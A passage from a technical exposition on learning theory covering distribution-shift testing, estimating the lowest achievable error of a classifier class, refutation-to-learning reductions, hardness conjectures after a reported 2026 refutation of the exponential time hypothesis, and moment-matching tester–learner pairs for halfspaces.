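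With arbitrary labels the guarantee is weaker and involves λ, the smallest sum of old error and new error that any one classifier in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues show that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose both sources have the same marginal and the old labels follow a classifier f. The new labels may follow f, or they may be the exact opposite. The learner sees the same data either way and has to accept because the marginals are equal. If its classifier is nearly perfect on the new source in the first case, it is wrong almost everywhere in the second, where λ = 1. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in how the labels depend on the inputs. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ cannot in general be estimated without labels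 from the new source.

Stavropoulos also points out that, with arbitrary labels, the standard guarantee is too weak to show that an accepted classifier is near-optimal. It bounds the error by λ + opt + ε, where opt refers to the old source. If the two sources are identical, λ = 2·opt and the bound becomes 3·opt + ε. With opt = 0.08 and ε = 0.01, the learner may accept and return a classifier with error 0.25. Stavropoulos proposes a stricter requirement: for every f in the class, h may disagree with f on at most a fraction err(f) + ε of the new inputs, where err(f) is f's error on the old source. Adding f's error on the new source to both sides shows that h's error there is at most λ + ε. When there is no shift, an efficient learner that meets this requirement can be used to build an efficient agnostic learner.

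A rejection also does not prove that the shift is harmful, because the learner only has to accept when the marginals are equal. *Tolerant* TDS learners must also accept shifts up to size θ. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a tolerant learner whose error bound is 2θ + 2ε when the labels are noise-free, so tolerating larger shifts weakens the guarantee on acceptance.

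TDS learning can require exponentially many examples even with noise-free labels. For convex sets with Gaussian training inputs and ε at most 0.1, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that any TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04n) examples from one of the two sources when the dimension n is large enough. At n = 1,000, this would be about 10^12 examples.

*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) proves a statistical query lower bound of n^Ω(1/ε²) for intersections of two halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs. The previous bound had only about log(1/ε) in the exponent. In their construction, the label is +1 only in an extremely thin slab through the origin. Gaussian inputs almost never land in the slab, so the training labels are essentially all −1 and do not reveal its direction. The new source puts a probability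 of at least 20ε on the middle of the slab but matches the Gaussian's moments up to a degree of order 1/ε². A sound learner has to detect the difference, which statistical query algorithms cannot do efficiently. For single halfspaces, Stavropoulos proves a bound of n^Ω(1/ε) under the stricter requirement with arbitrary labels.

These results all assume Gaussian training inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that an efficient TDS learner for halfspaces that assumes nothing about the training or test input distribution would give an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), which is a long-standing open problem. They also show that the difficulty under shift disappears if the learner can choose inputs and request their labels before it sees the new data.

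## Estimating the lowest error the class can reach

Subtracting opt from the held-out error gives the excess error. If estimates of both are accurate to within 0.01, the difference is accurate to within 0.02, which is enough to distinguish Case A of the threshold example (excess error 0.25) from Case B (excess error 0). But the estimate of opt has to be valid for the data at hand. An estimate that is valid only for Gaussian inputs can fail on the same data as a learner that needs Gaussian inputs.

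### Exhaustive search

The direct way to estimate opt is to try every classifier in the class on one labelled sample and take the lowest error rate. With a rich class this estimate can be too low, because some classifier may fit the sample by luck. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this richness. A class *shatters* a set of points if its classifiers can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters.

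Thresholds that assign +1 to everything right of the cut-off have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. In the plane, they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot shatter any set of four points. Convex sets shatter any finite set of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite.

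With on the order of d/ε² examples, with high probability, every classifier in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook proves this for every data distribution. The lowest training error is then within ε of opt.

The search is quick for thresholds. A sample of m distinct inputs divides the line into m + 1 gaps, and all cut-offs in the same gap make the same training mistakes, so m + 1 trials cover the whole class. The lowest error found is 0 in Case A and close to 0.25 in Case B. Subtracting each of these errors from the held-out error of 0.25 gives the correct excess error in both cases.

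For halfspaces, the obstacle is the number of trials. In ten dimensions d is 11, so if ε = 0.05 and we assume the hidden constant is 1, the sample has 4,400 examples. Halfspaces can label these examples in about 10^30 different ways. In general, the number of labelings grows like (1/ε)^O(n), which is exponential in the dimension n.

An exhaustive search also returns the classifier with the lowest training error, so it is itself an agnostic learner that needs no assumption about the marginal. Anyone with enough compute to run it would not need the learner being diagnosed. Estimating opt is therefore useful for diagnosis mainly if it takes less computation than finding a classifier that achieves opt.

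### Estimates that need fewer examples than learning

For linear prediction, estimating the lowest error can take far fewer labelled examples than finding a good predictor. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2019) gives a way to estimate how much of the variance in the labels the best linear function of the inputs explains. When the inputs have mean 0 and identity covariance (every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated), the estimate needs on the order of √n examples in n dimensions, while finding a good linear function takes on the order of n.

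The estimate needs fewer examples because it compares them in pairs. Suppose the labels have mean 0 and variance 1, and let β be the average of y·x, which is the coefficient vector of the best linear function. The explained variance is ‖β‖². For two independent examples, the product y₁y₂(x₁·x₂) has expected value β·β = ‖β‖², so averaging it over all pairs estimates the explained variance without finding β. A single product is typically off by about √n, but m examples give about m²/2 pairs, so the average is off by about √n/m. With a million dimensions, 20,000 examples and purely random labels, the typical error is about 0.07. The number of examples must be at least on the order of √n, since with fewer no algorithm can reliably distinguish pure noise from labels that are almost noise-free.

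The labels can have any relationship to the inputs, as in agnostic learning. The inputs need the right covariance and bounded fourth moments, which excludes inputs that are occasionally enormous. These conditions are much weaker than requiring Gaussian inputs. If the inputs have light tails, order n unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the covariance and rescale the inputs to meet the covariance condition. Kong and Valiant prove that some condition is unavoidable. With no assumption on the covariance or the size of the coefficients, even distinguishing noise-free linear labels from pure noise takes order n labelled examples. With an unknown covariance, bounded coefficients and independent noise, they can estimate the noise to within about ε from roughly n^(1−√ε) examples. For ε = 0.01 the exponent is 0.9, so most of the reduction below order n is lost.

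For halfspaces, however, the explained variance gives only an upper bound on opt. If a linear function predicts ±1 labels with mean squared error v, its sign is wrong on at most a fraction v of inputs, because every wrong sign contributes at least 1 to the squared error. So opt ≤ v, but the bound can be loose. For Gaussian inputs labelled by a noise-free halfspace through the origin, the best linear function has v = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 while opt is 0, so the bound could not show that a held-out error of 0.25 was avoidable.

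A large v does not show that opt is high either. Suppose x is a single standard Gaussian input, and its label is the sign of x when |x| is below 1.18 and the opposite sign beyond that. The two regions' contributions to the covariance between x and the label cancel, so the best linear function explains none of the label's variance and v = 1. But the classifier that outputs the sign of x is wrong only 24% of the time.

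To estimate opt, Kong and Valiant assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β·x)), the logistic model. The best linear classifier is then the sign of β·x, and its error depends only on the variance of β·x. If the covariance is the identity, order √n examples are again enough. But this method relies on the Gaussian marginal, whose failure is one of the two suspected causes, and on a noise model that an agnostic learner does not need. An analyst with other evidence for both assumptions can use it. Otherwise, a high estimate of opt may be another result of the same violated assumption.

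Blum and Hu's 2018 method avoids this, but for a much simpler class, unions of k intervals on a line. It estimates the lowest error that any such union can reach. These unions have VC dimension 2k, so learning a good one takes a number of labels that grows with k. Estimating the lowest error takes a number of labels that depends only on the accuracy, although it also takes a pool of unlabelled inputs that grows with k. The method works for any marginal because, on a line, one can replace each input by its rank among the unlabelled inputs, which makes the distribution nearly uniform and still maps intervals to intervals. In Case A, this would stretch the narrow range [0.50, 0.51) over the whole unit interval. In many dimensions, no such rescaling turns every marginal into a Gaussian while mapping halfspaces to halfspaces.

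Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating decision tree learnability with polylogarithmic sample complexity*, study the usual algorithms for building decision trees, which repeatedly split the data on the coordinate that best separates the labels. From a large unlabelled data set, they estimate the error of the tree that a version of the algorithm would build if someone labelled all of it. To classify a test point, they need only the splits on its path through the tree, and they choose each split using a small random batch of labels. The number of labels per test point grows only as a power of the logarithm of the tree's size.

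This estimate holds for any labelling function, any unlabelled training set and any test set. But it estimates the error of the algorithm's own output, so it is a substitute for held-out error that takes few resources and has the same ambiguity. Relating it to opt requires inputs distributed uniformly over {±1}^n and a monotone labelling function, meaning that changing a given coordinate from −1 to +1 can move the label in only one direction. Under those assumptions, the tree's error is at most ε above that of the best tree of a smaller size, so the tree's error minus ε is a lower bound on opt for trees of that smaller size.

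Without monotonicity, the estimate can be far from opt. Suppose the label is the product of two coordinates out of many. A tree with four leaves computes it, but no single coordinate is correlated with the label, so the algorithm's early splits are arbitrary. Blanc and colleagues cite examples of this kind, in which the algorithm may build a tree of size exponential in n before it does better than guessing. The estimated error would then be close to ½, although opt is 0.

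### Refutation

These methods save labelled examples. Whether estimating opt can also save computation is a separate question, and an easier problem called refutation largely answers it. Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, define it for a fixed marginal. An algorithm receives m labelled examples and has to distinguish two cases:

- **Structure:** some classifier c in the class has correlation at least δ with the labels, meaning that the average of c(x)·y is at least δ.
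- **Noise:** the labels are independent fair coin flips.

A refutation algorithm must be right with probability at least 2/3 in both the structure and noise cases, and may give either answer on all other data. The correlation of a classifier is 1 − 2·err, so "structure" means that opt is at most (1 − δ)/2. In the noise case, every classifier has error ½. An estimate of opt accurate to better than δ/4 would therefore solve the refutation problem.

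With unlimited computation, one can solve it by finding the highest correlation that any classifier achieves on the sample. This works once the sample is large enough that no classifier fits random labels well. The Rademacher complexity measures exactly this:

R_m = E[ max over c in the class of (1/m)·Σ σᵢc(xᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are fair coin flips with values ±1. It depends on the marginal, whereas the VC dimension covers the worst marginal. If halfspaces shatter the m sample points, for example, they fit every labelling perfectly, R_m is 1 and the sample is useless for refutation. When R_m is well below δ, the two cases look different. Kothari and Livni define refutation complexity as the number of examples needed when the algorithm also has to be fast.

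### Refuting with a learner and held-out error

Anyone with an efficient agnostic learner can refute by training it and measuring its held-out error. Suppose that "structure" means opt ≤ 0.10 and that the learner has ε = 0.05. The procedure is:

1. Train the learner on one part of the sample and obtain h.
2. Measure the error of h on 200 examples from the other part.
3. Output "structure" if the held-out error is below 0.3, and "noise" otherwise.

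In the structure case, the learner's guarantee gives err(h) ≤ 0.15, so by Hoeffding's inequality the held-out error reaches 0.3 with probability below 0.02%. In the noise case, h was chosen without the held-out labels, which are coin flips, so err(h) is exactly ½ and a held-out error below 0.3 is even less likely. In Kothari and Livni's general version, the refuter needs about twice as many examples as the learner, plus on the order of 1/δ² more.

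A low held-out error justifies the answer "structure" without any assumption about the inputs, because it shows that the labels are predictable however h was found. The answer "noise" depends on the learner's guarantee, since a held-out error near ½ implies that opt is high only if the learner would have found a good classifier had there been one.

The guarantee can fail for the threshold learner with its grid of cut-offs. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0.50, 0.51), as in Case A, but the labels change sign at 0.505. Every cut-off on the grid is wrong on half the inputs, so the held-out error is close to ½ and the procedure outputs "noise", even though a cut-off at 0.505 would make no errors. Someone diagnosing a failed classifier doesn't know whether the guarantee holds, so they can't use the procedure to conclude that opt is high.

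Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, studies the setting where some classifier in the class fits the labels perfectly, and makes the dependence on the learner's guarantee explicit. His refuter must tell whether the labels on an arbitrary list of inputs are consistent with the class or random. It takes a list ten times as long as the learner's training sample, trains the learner on random entries from the list, and uses the result to predict the label of one more random entry. If the labels are consistent with the class, the prediction is wrong with probability at most 1/3. If they are random, it is wrong with probability at least 0.4, because the test entry was in the training data with probability at most 1/10 and otherwise the prediction is a guess. Repeating the test makes the two cases easier to tell apart. Since the list can contain any inputs, the learner has to work for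 every marginal distribution, and a guarantee that covers only Gaussian inputs is not enough.

Refutation alone would not distinguish Case A from Case B. The best threshold has correlation 1 in one case (opt = 0) and 0.5 in the other (opt = 0.25), and both count as structure for any δ up to 0.5. Telling them apart requires a property tester, which Kothari and Livni describe as accepting if the best correlation is at least α and rejecting if it is at most α − ε. They point out that property testing can be harder than improper learning. An improper learner's error can be well below opt, so that error does not determine opt.

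### From refutation back to learning

The converse is more surprising, because it builds a learner, which has to return a classifier, from a refuter, which returns one word. Kothari and Livni prove that a refuter that uses m examples and time T can be turned into an agnostic learner with excess error at most δ + ε for the same marginal. The learner uses on the order of m³/ε² examples and time T·m²/ε².

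The proof replaces the labels in the refuter's input with coin flips, one at a time. If all m labels are genuine and some classifier is correlated with them, the refuter outputs "structure" with probability at least 2/3. If all the labels are random, it does so with probability at most 1/3. At least one replacement must therefore lower the probability by at least 1/(3m), so the refuter's output depends slightly on whether the label at that position is genuine. To classify a new input x, the learner puts x in that position, tries the labels +1 and −1, and chooses the one that makes "structure" more likely. The right position isn't known in advance, so the learner builds a candidate classifier for each position and keeps the one that does best on fresh labelled examples. The learner uses held-out error only to rank the candidates, which doesn't require an estimate of opt.

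The resulting classifier is barely better than guessing, with a correlation of about 2/(3m). Boosting, a standard method, combines many such weak classifiers into a strong one. It takes on the order of m²/ε² rounds with m examples each, which gives the m³/ε². The form of boosting used here changes only the labels between rounds, so the inputs keep their marginal distribution. Vadhan's converse uses a form that changes the distribution of the inputs, so his equivalence holds only for learning under all marginals. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) extends his equivalence to agnostic learning under all marginals, again with a polynomial increase in the number of examples in each direction.

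For a refuter that needs 1,000 examples, with ε = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 10^11 examples. The equivalence therefore shows what is possible in polynomial time, but it isn't a practical way to build a learner. It is also consistent with estimates that need far fewer examples than learning. Kong and Valiant's estimate needs on the order of √n examples, and cubing that gives n^1.5, which is more than the order n that learning requires.

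The consequence for computation is much less encouraging. A polynomial-time algorithm that estimated opt accurately for every data distribution would give a polynomial-time refuter, and hence a polynomial-time agnostic learner that needs no assumption on the inputs. If no such learner exists for halfspaces, no such estimate of opt exists either. (*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* also uses refutation to show that label queries give testable learners little help.)

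### Hardness conjectures after October 2026

The belief that assumption-free agnostic learning is hard rests partly on conjectures, and one well-known conjecture about hard problems, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was shown to be false in October 2026. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's paper without human input. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives OpenAI's running time as 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), times a polynomial, for clauses of any fixed width.

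This exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH, but faster than n^c for every c below 1, so the running time is still far from polynomial. The hardness results for learning mostly say that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so the effect on them depends on whether their assumptions needed anything as strong as ETH.

NP-hardness results assume only that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms (in some cases, no randomised ones), which the new algorithms don't refute. But these results typically apply to proper learners. Kothari and Livni mention a class of simple logical formulas, ORs of three ANDs, that is easy to learn improperly but hard to learn properly unless RP = NP. Researchers have needed other assumptions to show that improper learning is also hard.

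One source of such assumptions is the difficulty of refuting random constraint problems. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) shows that improper learning is hard if it is hard to distinguish samples that some classifier fits perfectly from random ones. *How to refute a random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) explains that the method turns each constraint into a labelled example. For the constraint "the product of variables 3, 8 and 20 is +1", where every variable is ±1, the input is the list of variables and the label is the required product. An assignment that satisfies most constraints then acts as a classifier with low error, but if the required products are random, no classifier can predict them. Testing a learner on a held-out set would distinguish the two cases, so learning must be hard if distinguishing them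 is hard.

**Halfspaces.** Daniely (2016) assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish random product constraints (known as random K-XOR) from constraints that some assignment almost satisfies. Under this assumption, efficient agnostic learners of halfspaces cannot do much better than guessing on some distributions, even when opt is a small constant. The new algorithms rule out the stronger assumption that, for fixed K, distinguishing the two cases takes exponential time. One can keep a random selection of order n constraints, add a circuit that counts how many are satisfied, and write the whole as a 3-SAT formula with order n variables, which can then be solved in time 2^o(n). The new algorithms do not affect the polynomial-time assumption that Daniely's result needs.

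Evidence that **DNF formulas** are hard to learn even from noise-free labels is also evidence that they are hard to learn agnostically, because agnostic learning is at least as hard. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's 2016 result relies on the conjecture, as Vadhan states it, that for every constant c there is a clause width k such that no polynomial-time algorithm can prove random k-SAT formulas with n^c clauses unsatisfiable. The new algorithms can decide these formulas, but they take almost exponential time, so they don't refute this conjecture either. Vadhan points out that the conjecture can't explain all of the difficulty, because even its strongest plausible form gives only a quasipolynomial lower bound for DNF, while the best algorithm he cites takes time exponential in about n^(1/3).

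**Lattice problems.** The 2013 paper by Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz also describes an earlier result for halfspaces, which assumes that it is hard to find an unusually short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The result rules out efficient learners with error at most opt + ε, but not efficient learners whose error is a larger multiple of opt. This assumption also concerns polynomial time, so a faster exponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT does not contradict it.

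**Sparse parities.** *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* relies on the conjecture that when a noisy label is determined by the product of k of n coordinates, finding those k coordinates takes time n^Ω(k). If the conjecture holds, no class that contains all such products has an agnostic testable learner that runs in time n^o(k) for uniform inputs. The new algorithms offer no shortcut for small k, because trying all sets of k coordinates takes time about n^k, far less than those algorithms need for 3-SAT with n variables.

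Statistical query lower bounds need no conjecture at all, because they restrict the kind of algorithm instead. The October results cannot affect them.

Lower bounds derived directly from ETH would need a new basis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such bounds survive with a slightly smaller exponent under an older hypothesis from 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0, which is consistent with the new algorithms. The older hypothesis typically rules out time 2^(n^(1−ε)) where ETH ruled out 2^o(n).

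The new algorithms also don't seem to give a faster exhaustive search over halfspaces. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, shows that if a machine can guess a solution and check it in t steps, an ordinary algorithm can find the answer in time 2^O(t·log log t/√log t). To check a guessed halfspace, the machine must read about n/ε² examples with n coordinates each, so t is at least about n²/ε². The running time is then exponential in almost n², which is slower than trying all the (1/ε)^O(n) labellings.

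Fortnow says the travelling salesman problem does not get faster to solve for the same kind of reason, because writing it as 3-SAT takes too many variables. Even a logarithmic factor is too much, since the new bounds are no longer subexponential in n for problems whose natural encoding needs n log n variables (*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, 2026). For 3-SAT itself, the gain is so far only asymptotic. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type do not beat the earlier ones on general formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

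## Testing the inputs for the properties the learner needs

Probably no fast algorithm can accurately estimate opt for halfspaces on every data distribution. Testing the inputs avoids this problem because it allows the algorithm to return no estimate for some distributions. When the inputs are suitable, the learner's guarantee holds and can be used to bound opt.

### Tester–learner pairs

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan define a tester–learner pair for an agnostic learner A whose guarantee, with parameters ε and δ, holds when the inputs have a fixed marginal distribution D₀, such as the standard Gaussian. A tester T forms such a pair with A if T is sound and complete. Soundness means that if T accepts data from a distribution D with probability at least 1/4, then A's error on D is at most opt + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Completeness means that T accepts with probability at least 3/4 if the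 marginal is D₀.

Soundness applies to every data distribution, but completeness applies only when the marginal distribution of the inputs is D₀. If the marginal is different but A would still do well, T may accept or reject.

Because the constants 1/4 and 3/4 leave a lot of room for error in a single run, the analyst can run T nine times on fresh samples and take a majority vote. The vote accepts with probability below 0.05 if a single run accepts with probability below 1/4, and with probability above 0.95 if a single run accepts with probability at least 3/4. So for any D, either A misses opt + ε with probability at most δ, or the vote accepts with probability below 0.05. The probability that the vote accepts and A misses opt + ε is therefore at most the larger of δ and 0.05.

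In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) define the tester and learner as one algorithm that either rejects or returns a classifier. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier it returns has error at most opt + ε.

Even if the test accepts a bad classifier in at most 5% of runs, more than 5% of the accepted classifiers can be bad. For example, if the learner failed on every data set an analyst tested, up to 5% of the data sets could still pass, and every accepted classifier would be bad.

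### What acceptance and rejection establish

After acceptance, err(h) ≤ opt + ε, up to the failure probability above. Rearranging gives

opt ≥ err(h) − ε.

Suppose the test accepts with ε = 0.01 and the classifier is wrong on 25% of 18,500 held-out examples. With 95% confidence, its true error is at least 0.24, so opt, the lowest error of any classifier in the class, is at least 0.23. A different learner for the same class could lower the error by at most about two percentage points. The high error therefore comes from the limits of the class or from label noise. Acceptance does not distinguish between these causes, because opt includes both.

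If the learner is proper, opt is also at most err(h). The pair then determines opt to within ε, plus the held-out set's sampling error, on any data it accepts.

A rejection establishes less than an acceptance. With the majority vote, a tester rejects inputs that have the marginal D₀ less than 5% of the time, so a rejection is good evidence that the assumption is false. But the classifier may still be close to optimal even when the assumption is false. Showing that the learner missed a better classifier requires further evidence, such as another classifier from the same class with a lower held-out error.

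A label-oblivious tester uses only the inputs, so one acceptance covers every labelling of those inputs. A hospital that predicts twenty diagnoses from the same measurements could test the measurements once, rather than once for each diagnosis.

### A test for the threshold learner

The threshold learner's grid of cut-offs 0, 0.01, …, 1 divides [0, 1] into 100 cells. The learner failed in Case A because all the inputs fell into the same cell. This suggests a test that accepts only if each cell contains at most 3% of the inputs.

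To see why this is enough, let t* be the best cut-off and let g be the grid point at the left end of its cell. The classifiers with cut-offs g and t* disagree only on inputs between g and t*, all of which lie in that one cell. If the cell has probability at most 0.03, then

err(g) ≤ err(t*) + 0.03 = opt + 0.03.

So the grid contains a cut-off within 0.03 of opt, whatever the labels are. (Using the grid point on the right when that is better would halve the 0.03.)

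Sampling adds two small terms. With 665,000 training inputs, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with a 5% risk of failure over all 100 cells, no cell's true probability exceeds its observed share by more than 0.0024. Choosing the cut-off by training error adds at most 0.005, again with a 5% risk of failure. The total is below 0.04, so the learner and the cell test form a tester–learner pair with ε = 0.04.

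In Case B, where the inputs are uniform and 25% of the labels are noise, each cell has probability 1% and the test accepts. The held-out error of 0.25, known to within 0.01, then shows that opt is at least 0.20. The certificate of loss gave a lower bound of only 0.12 on the same data.

The test also accepts many non-uniform input distributions. If the inputs have density 2x on [0, 1], the cell from a to a + 0.01 has probability 0.02a + 0.0001, which is largest in the last cell, at 1.99%. A standard goodness-of-fit test would reject uniformity within about a hundred inputs, but the learner only needs no cell to be too full. Any density that stays clearly below 3 passes. Lowering the limit to 1.5% would tighten the bound on the excess error, but the test would then reject the density 2x.

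A test can reject the inputs for a reason unrelated to the learner's error. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0.50, 0.51), as in Case A, but every label is +1 before noise flips 25% of them. No threshold has error below 0.25, and the learner achieves 0.25 by labelling everything +1.

| Data | Fullest cell | Test | Held-out error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 1% | accept | 0.25 | 0 |
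| Case A | 100% | reject | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inputs of Case A, constant label with 25% noise | 100% | reject | 0.25 | 0 |

The inputs in the last two rows have the same distribution, so no test that ignores the labels can distinguish the rows. For thresholds, an exhaustive search over cut-offs shows whether a perfect one exists. It finds one at 0.5075 in Case A, but no cut-off in the last row has an error below 0.25.

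### Why no test can confirm a Gaussian

No finite sample can show that inputs are Gaussian, so we can't use a direct test for this to decide whether to trust a halfspace learner. Closeness is usually measured here by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Gollakota and colleagues give a short argument that a tester cannot distinguish a Gaussian from some distributions at distance 1, the maximum.

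Suppose the tester uses m inputs. Draw N = 10m² points from a Gaussian, and let D̂ be the distribution that picks one of these points uniformly at random. An input is one of these N points with probability 1 under D̂ and 0 under the Gaussian, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. A sample of m inputs from D̂ contains a repeated point with probability at most m²/(2N) = 5%. Without repeats, the sample is m independent draws from the Gaussian. A tester that accepts Gaussian inputs with probability at least 0.75 therefore accepts D̂ with probability at least 0.70, averaged over the choice of the N points. Increasing m does not help, because N can increase with it.

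Real data are also at total variation distance 1 from any Gaussian, because a computer stores each measurement with finitely many digits, which makes the distribution of recorded inputs discrete. A test that enforced closeness in total variation would therefore have to reject all real data.

Discrete domains avoid this impossibility, but testing them still takes many examples. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan note that testing whether inputs are uniform over the 2^n corners of a cube takes on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² examples, which is about 10^17 for n = 100 and ε = 0.1.

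For the halfspace learner, though, D̂ is harmless when N is large. Averages over many points drawn from a Gaussian are close to averages over the Gaussian itself, and this includes the average gap between a halfspace and its polynomial approximation. A useful test therefore doesn't need to distinguish D̂ from a Gaussian, just as the cell test doesn't distinguish the density 2x from a uniform one.

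Bun and colleagues fix a class of events in advance and compare two distributions only on those events. Their *fooling distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event in the class. If the class has VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² inputs are enough to check that every event has the right probability to within about ε, although the computation may be slow.

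They also show that any tester–learner pair can perform such a check. For halfspaces, the check labels the unknown inputs +1, mixes in an equal number of computer-generated Gaussian inputs labelled −1, and gives the mixture to the pair. If some halfspace's probability is γ higher under the unknown distribution than under the Gaussian, that halfspace predicts the labels with error ½ − γ/2. If the unknown inputs are Gaussian, the labels are random and no classifier can predict them better than guessing. When γ is clearly above 2ε, the pair must either reject or return a classifier that is noticeably better than guessing. A pair for halfspaces must therefore be able to detect any halfspace whose probability is far from its Gaussian value.

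### Using moments to check every direction

The cell test does not extend directly to many dimensions, because a grid with the same spacing in n dimensions has 100^n cells. A halfspace depends only on the projection v·x of the input onto one direction v, so it would be enough to check that the projection onto every direction behaves well, but there are infinitely many directions.

Moments, the averages of products of input coordinates, cover all of them at once. In two dimensions,

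(v·x)² = v₁²x₁² + 2v₁v₂x₁x₂ + v₂²x₂²,

so the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² determine the average of (v·x)² for every v. In the same way, the moments of degree k, of which there are at most n^k, determine the average of (v·x)^k in every direction.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester for halfspaces compares these moments with those of a standard Gaussian, up to degree

Δ = ⌊ε⁻⁴ · ln⁴(1/ε)⌋.

It works as follows:

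1. For each coordinate, estimate how often its absolute value exceeds a large cut-off t. Reject if the estimate is at least ε/(10n).
2. Draw a fresh sample and discard every input that has a coordinate beyond t.
3. For every product of coordinates of degree at most Δ, average it over the remaining inputs. Reject if any average differs from its Gaussian value by more than 1/(2n^Δ).
4. Otherwise, accept.

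Under the Gaussian, a product in which some coordinate appears an odd number of times has average 0. Otherwise, each coordinate that appears a times contributes a factor of (a − 1)(a − 3)···1 to the average, so x₁² has average 1, and x₁⁴ and x₁⁴x₂² both have average 3.

Without truncation at t, extreme values too rare to appear in any sample could make a moment infinite. The tolerance in step 3 is tiny because (v·x)^k expands into as many as n^k terms, and their errors could add up.

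The learner discards the same extreme inputs from its training sample and runs L1 polynomial regression on the rest, with degree about ε⁻⁴ · ln³(1/ε). It labels any new input with a coordinate beyond t as +1, which adds little error because the tester has checked that such inputs are rare.

### From matching moments to a near-optimal classifier

The proof has to show that L1 regression succeeds on any inputs that pass the test. L1 regression needs a low-degree polynomial that is close on average to the best halfspace. Such a polynomial exists if few inputs fall very near the halfspace's boundary or far from the origin, and Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that matching moments make both kinds of input rare.

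The first step bounds the probability that an input lies far from the origin along a given direction v. For a Gaussian, the average of (v·x)^k is at most k^(k/2) when k is even. The tested inputs have nearly the same moments as the Gaussian, so their average is at most (2√k)^k. By Markov's inequality, |v·x| then exceeds 4√k with probability at most 2^(−k), for every direction v and every even k up to Δ.

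**Anti-concentration.** The second step shows that v·x falls in any given interval of length ε with probability O(ε). This is harder, because the function that equals 1 on the interval and 0 elsewhere is not a polynomial, so moments do not determine its average. The proof replaces it with a function g that is 1 on the interval and falls linearly to 0 over a distance ε on each side. It then approximates g by a polynomial q of degree r and compares averages:

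average of g on the inputs ≈ average of q on the inputs ≈ average of q under a Gaussian ≈ average of g under a Gaussian = O(ε).

The middle step uses the matching moments. The first and third steps need q to be close to g, and this requirement produces the fourth power of 1/ε. On a window from −w to w, the best q of degree r has error on the order of w/(εr), because g has slopes of 1/ε. Outside the window q can grow very fast, so w must be at least on the order of √r to keep q's contribution there small. The error is then about 1/(ε√r), which is below ε only if r is at least on the order of 1/ε⁴.

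The last step approximates the halfspace with a polynomial. It first replaces the halfspace's jump with a ramp that climbs from −1 to +1 over a width of 2ε. The ramp differs from the halfspace only in that band, which has probability O(ε) by anti-concentration. A polynomial then approximates the ramp inside a window, and concentration bounds the average error outside it. The polynomial is within O(ε) of the halfspace on average, so the learner's error is at most opt + O(ε) for any labels.

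Completeness is simpler to prove. The tester accepts Gaussian inputs with probability at least 0.9, because truncation barely changes their moments and the sample is large enough for all the averages to be accurate.

### The required degree at ε = 0.1

For ε = 0.1, the formula gives Δ = 10⁴ × (2.3026)⁴, or about 281,000. The regression has degree about 122,000.

Even in ten dimensions, there are about 10^48 products of coordinates with degree at most 281,000. The Gaussian average of x₁^(281,100) has about 705,000 digits, and the tester has to match it to within a tolerance far below 1. If the hidden constants are 1, the truncation cut-off t is more than three million standard deviations.

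The running time, n^Õ(1/ε⁴), is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, whereas Rubinfeld and Vasilyan note that existing general-purpose tests of n-dimensional distributions take time exponential in n. But with an exponent of 281,000, the polynomial is smaller than 2^n only when n is above about six million. Their result therefore shows that testing need not take exponential time, although nobody could run the test at this accuracy.

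### Sandwiching polynomials

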